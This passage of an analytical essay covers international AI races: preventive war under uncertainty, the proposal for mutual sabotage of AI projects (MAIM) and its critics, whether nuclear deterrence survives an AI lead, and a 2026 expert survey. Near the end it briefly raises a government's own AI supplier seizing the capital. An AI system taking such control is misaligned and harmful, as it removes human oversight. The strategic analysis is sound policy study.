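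### Acting on incomplete information

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), study power shifts that happen because a state chooses to invest in weapons. In their model, there would be peace if the state's rival could see the investment clearly. The state wouldn't begin a large build-up, because it would know that its rival would attack before the weapons were ready. In the example above, the rising power gets only 0.3 from a war now, and it could do at least as well by bargaining without a build-up.

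If military investment is hard to see, a state may hope to finish its arsenal before its rival notices. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely a state is to launch them against rivals that aren't arming. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which removed a government that turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

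When a threat is rare, a government that acts on warnings is likely to act on false ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret project to dominate the world with AI. Spies raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the project exists and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. In 100 such situations, they would on average raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, and miss 2 real projects. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

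Better information might seem an obvious remedy, but it can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that each divide their effort between speed and safety. The chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where d is its lead in performance and m measures how decisive a lead is. If d is 0.5 and m is 1, the leader wins 62 percent of the time, so luck matters a good deal. If m is 10, it wins 99 percent of the time. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

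When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are almost level and cut corners on safety because a little extra speed could decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless leads are highly decisive. That exception matters here, since many people fear an AI race because they think even a small lead would be decisive.

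Mistaken beliefs have started races too. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

A government's estimate of when a rival's project will finish may matter more than whether it has detected the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state's estimate of when a rival will finish its weapons predicts preventive war better than whether the rival is arming. These estimates are especially poor for AI. Even among people who work on AI, forecasts of when it will be able to build its own successor differ by many years.

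### How long each response takes

Incumbents can copy a leader, unite against it, cut off its supplies, sabotage it or rely on their nuclear weapons. Past cases give a rough idea of how long these responses take.

| Response | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 16 days for OpenAI to match Mythos Preview, several months for developers with less computing power | The follower must have enough chips and may need to have started already |
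| Coalition | Nine months from the start of the Berlin blockade to the North Atlantic Treaty | Members have to agree on the threat |
| Export denial | Nine to 11 months for Japan and the Netherlands to follow American controls on chip-making equipment in October 2022 | Chips the leader already owns keep working |
| Sabotage | Perhaps hours to carry out, months or years to prepare | The leader can repair the damage |
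| Nuclear deterrence | No delay if the weapons exist, many years to build new submarines | Threats are believable only over vital interests |

Incumbents have usually been able to catch up by imitating the leader. Lawfare argues that weapons have always spread quickly to other nations able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster because digital technology is fairly easy to copy. This describes the past few years well, but it may not hold if the leader keeps its best system to itself.

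A coalition or an export ban would probably come too late to stop an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months. Neither would take away the chips the leader was already using, and in RAND's simulations even strong denial measures rarely stopped a leader whose technology improved itself. Both could still help afterwards if the leader needed foreign machines and materials to turn its new knowledge into factories and weapons.

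Governments can act much faster against companies on their own territory, where they can use court orders or the police. But friends in government could protect a company, or it could be so useful to the army that nobody wanted to shut it down.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rival states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one country control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States that expected sabotage would have less reason to try for dominance.

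A state might first covertly sabotage a rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and his colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without people.

Today's AI projects are easy targets because they depend on large, hot buildings full of expensive chips. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that developers could not easily protect these buildings by putting them underground.

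In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would know when to attack, because AI research is automated gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can become much more capable after training. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement with less information.

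Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can deter each other without a precise red line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down its power grid. They also argue that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to act. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take days or weeks. Nobody can settle this yet, but even several months would be short if a government spent most of them deciding whether to believe its spies' reports.

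How much sabotage could achieve is also uncertain. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other but never stopped each other's progress.

Sabotage can let a follower catch up even if it only delays the leader. Suppose the leader needs another 12 months to finish a project, and sabotage wastes a third of its time. It now needs 18 months, so a follower six months behind draws level. The leader would presumably sabotage the follower too, and the outcome would then depend on who was better at sabotage and at defending against it. The leader in AI might well be better at both.

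A more serious objection concerns why a state would stop at all. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND observe that a country that halts its own project loses the project, which is also what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. It might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage wastes an investment of 1. The country should go ahead if

100 × (1 − p) > 1 × p,

where p is the chance that sabotage stops it. Sabotage would have to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter the project. If the attempt also led to punishment worth 99, bringing the total loss to 100, a 50 percent chance of failure would be enough. This is why MIRI thinks that MAIM would have to rely on threats of much wider attacks, which are more likely to cause a war.

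Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still be useful against a determined state, because the state would have to spend heavily on defence and would reveal its intentions by refusing to back down. That is a reasonable reply, but slowing a dangerous project and learning about it falls short of the original promise to deter it.

The threat could also fail if Washington guessed that China wouldn't carry it out, and ignored it. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and so never act on their threat.

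According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. That balance would be hard to keep if AI greatly improved either hacking or defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will reduce the hardware a dangerous project needs. They add that MAIM can work only if states believe in it.

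Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest argument is that many of these dangers would exist without MAIM. If states are likely to sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, they are better off discussing in advance what would provoke an attack. Their critics mostly agree that frightened states might attack, but some want to give them fewer reasons to. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less tempted to strike first once their forces could survive an attack. Similarly, a country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to prevent it.

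### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a follower

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that nuclear weapons would limit what even a large AI lead could achieve. As long as a country can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, an opponent that threatens its survival risks being destroyed. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on issues that Russia cares about enough.

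To remove this protection, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's government and its forces, or shoot down almost every missile. Submarines make it very hard to destroy all the weapons at once, because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

Suppose a leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of destroying all ten is

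0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of about ten submarines would still miss at least one about 10 percent of the time. Winter-Levy says a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could be enough to make victory meaningless. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target. A president who heard that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to risk millions of lives on the system being right.

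*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's decision in a formula. If a first strike has a chance π of disarming the victim, D is the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails and I is the cost of the attack, then the smallest prize worth striking for is

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize has to be worth 910 if π is 10 percent, 102 if π is 50 percent and about 6 if π is 95 percent. AI could therefore make a first strike more tempting without making it perfect. The paper then argues that a race for human-level AI has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate its rival in every field. But this assumes the winner could neutralise the loser's nuclear weapons, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute.

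Defenders have cheap ways to stay hidden. They can drive missile launchers faster, cover roads with netting, build decoys and play recorded submarine sounds underwater. Many of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way to disable a nuclear force, because even a command bunker 700 metres underground depends on links to the outside. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AI has no reliable way into computers physically cut off from other networks.

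A very fast takeoff could overwhelm these defences. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it otherwise would have in a century. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines that will serve for decades. Before the last one goes on patrol, sensors could be well beyond anything the submarines' designers prepared for.

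The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and the same progress would help designers make submarines quieter. But Winter-Levy accepts that if a leader's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt, the rivals' nuclear forces would be vulnerable for a time.

An incumbent is least likely to notice a rival's lead in time when the lead comes from making better use of data the rival already collects. A state with huge quantities of satellite images and intercepted signals could use better AI to search them, and its rivals might never know that it had found their missile launchers. Filling the oceans with sensors or building a large missile shield, by contrast, would take years of conspicuous work, and rivals could respond.

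Even then, the leader's own government and armed forces would probably be slow to act on it. They would have to test the system, change their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the enemy. Weisiger thinks preventive war over AI is unlikely as long as leaders understand how limited the advantages of moving first would be. Those advantages would be limited in ordinary battles, he argues, because enemies learn to be unpredictable and a force that loses drones quickly needs factories to replace them. His argument is strongest for AI that is somewhat better than a good general, and applies less to AI that could design and build weapons far faster than any country does today.

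Nuclear weapons protect a state from other states, but they would be useless to a president whose own generals or AI supplier had taken control of the capital, because there would be no foreign attacker to retaliate against.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) surveyed more than 350 people with knowledge of AI, security, law, governance or civil society. It asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent the rules governing it would be.

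| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Two or three actors able to build frontier AI | 46% expect this |
| Dozens of states and other actors able to build it | 54% expect this |
| Coherence of AI governance | Mean score 32, median 29 |
| Governance score below 50 | More than 80% |
| Non-state actors gain leverage over states | 75% expect this |
| AI companies become the most powerful non-state actors | Almost 70% expect this |
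| Domestic institutions keep pace with AI | 5% expect this |

Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations were deeply divided about who would be able to build frontier AI. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60, and most scored towards one end of the scale or the other. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that one group expects better AI to keep requiring more computing power, while the other expects cheaper methods to let many more developers compete.

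More than 60 percent of respondents thought ability would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading AI company or a serious accident occurred, and 53 percent thought the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65 percent thought a major open-source release would make it less concentrated. More than 70 percent expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, which suggests that many think governments will respond only after something has gone wrong.

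Most respondents were foreign policy specialists, and many said they were very unsure, so their answers are weak evidence about how fast AI will improve but better evidence of what people close to governments believe. If those people expect dozens of countries and companies to reach the frontier, they are unlikely to spend much effort watching for one that pulls away from the rest.
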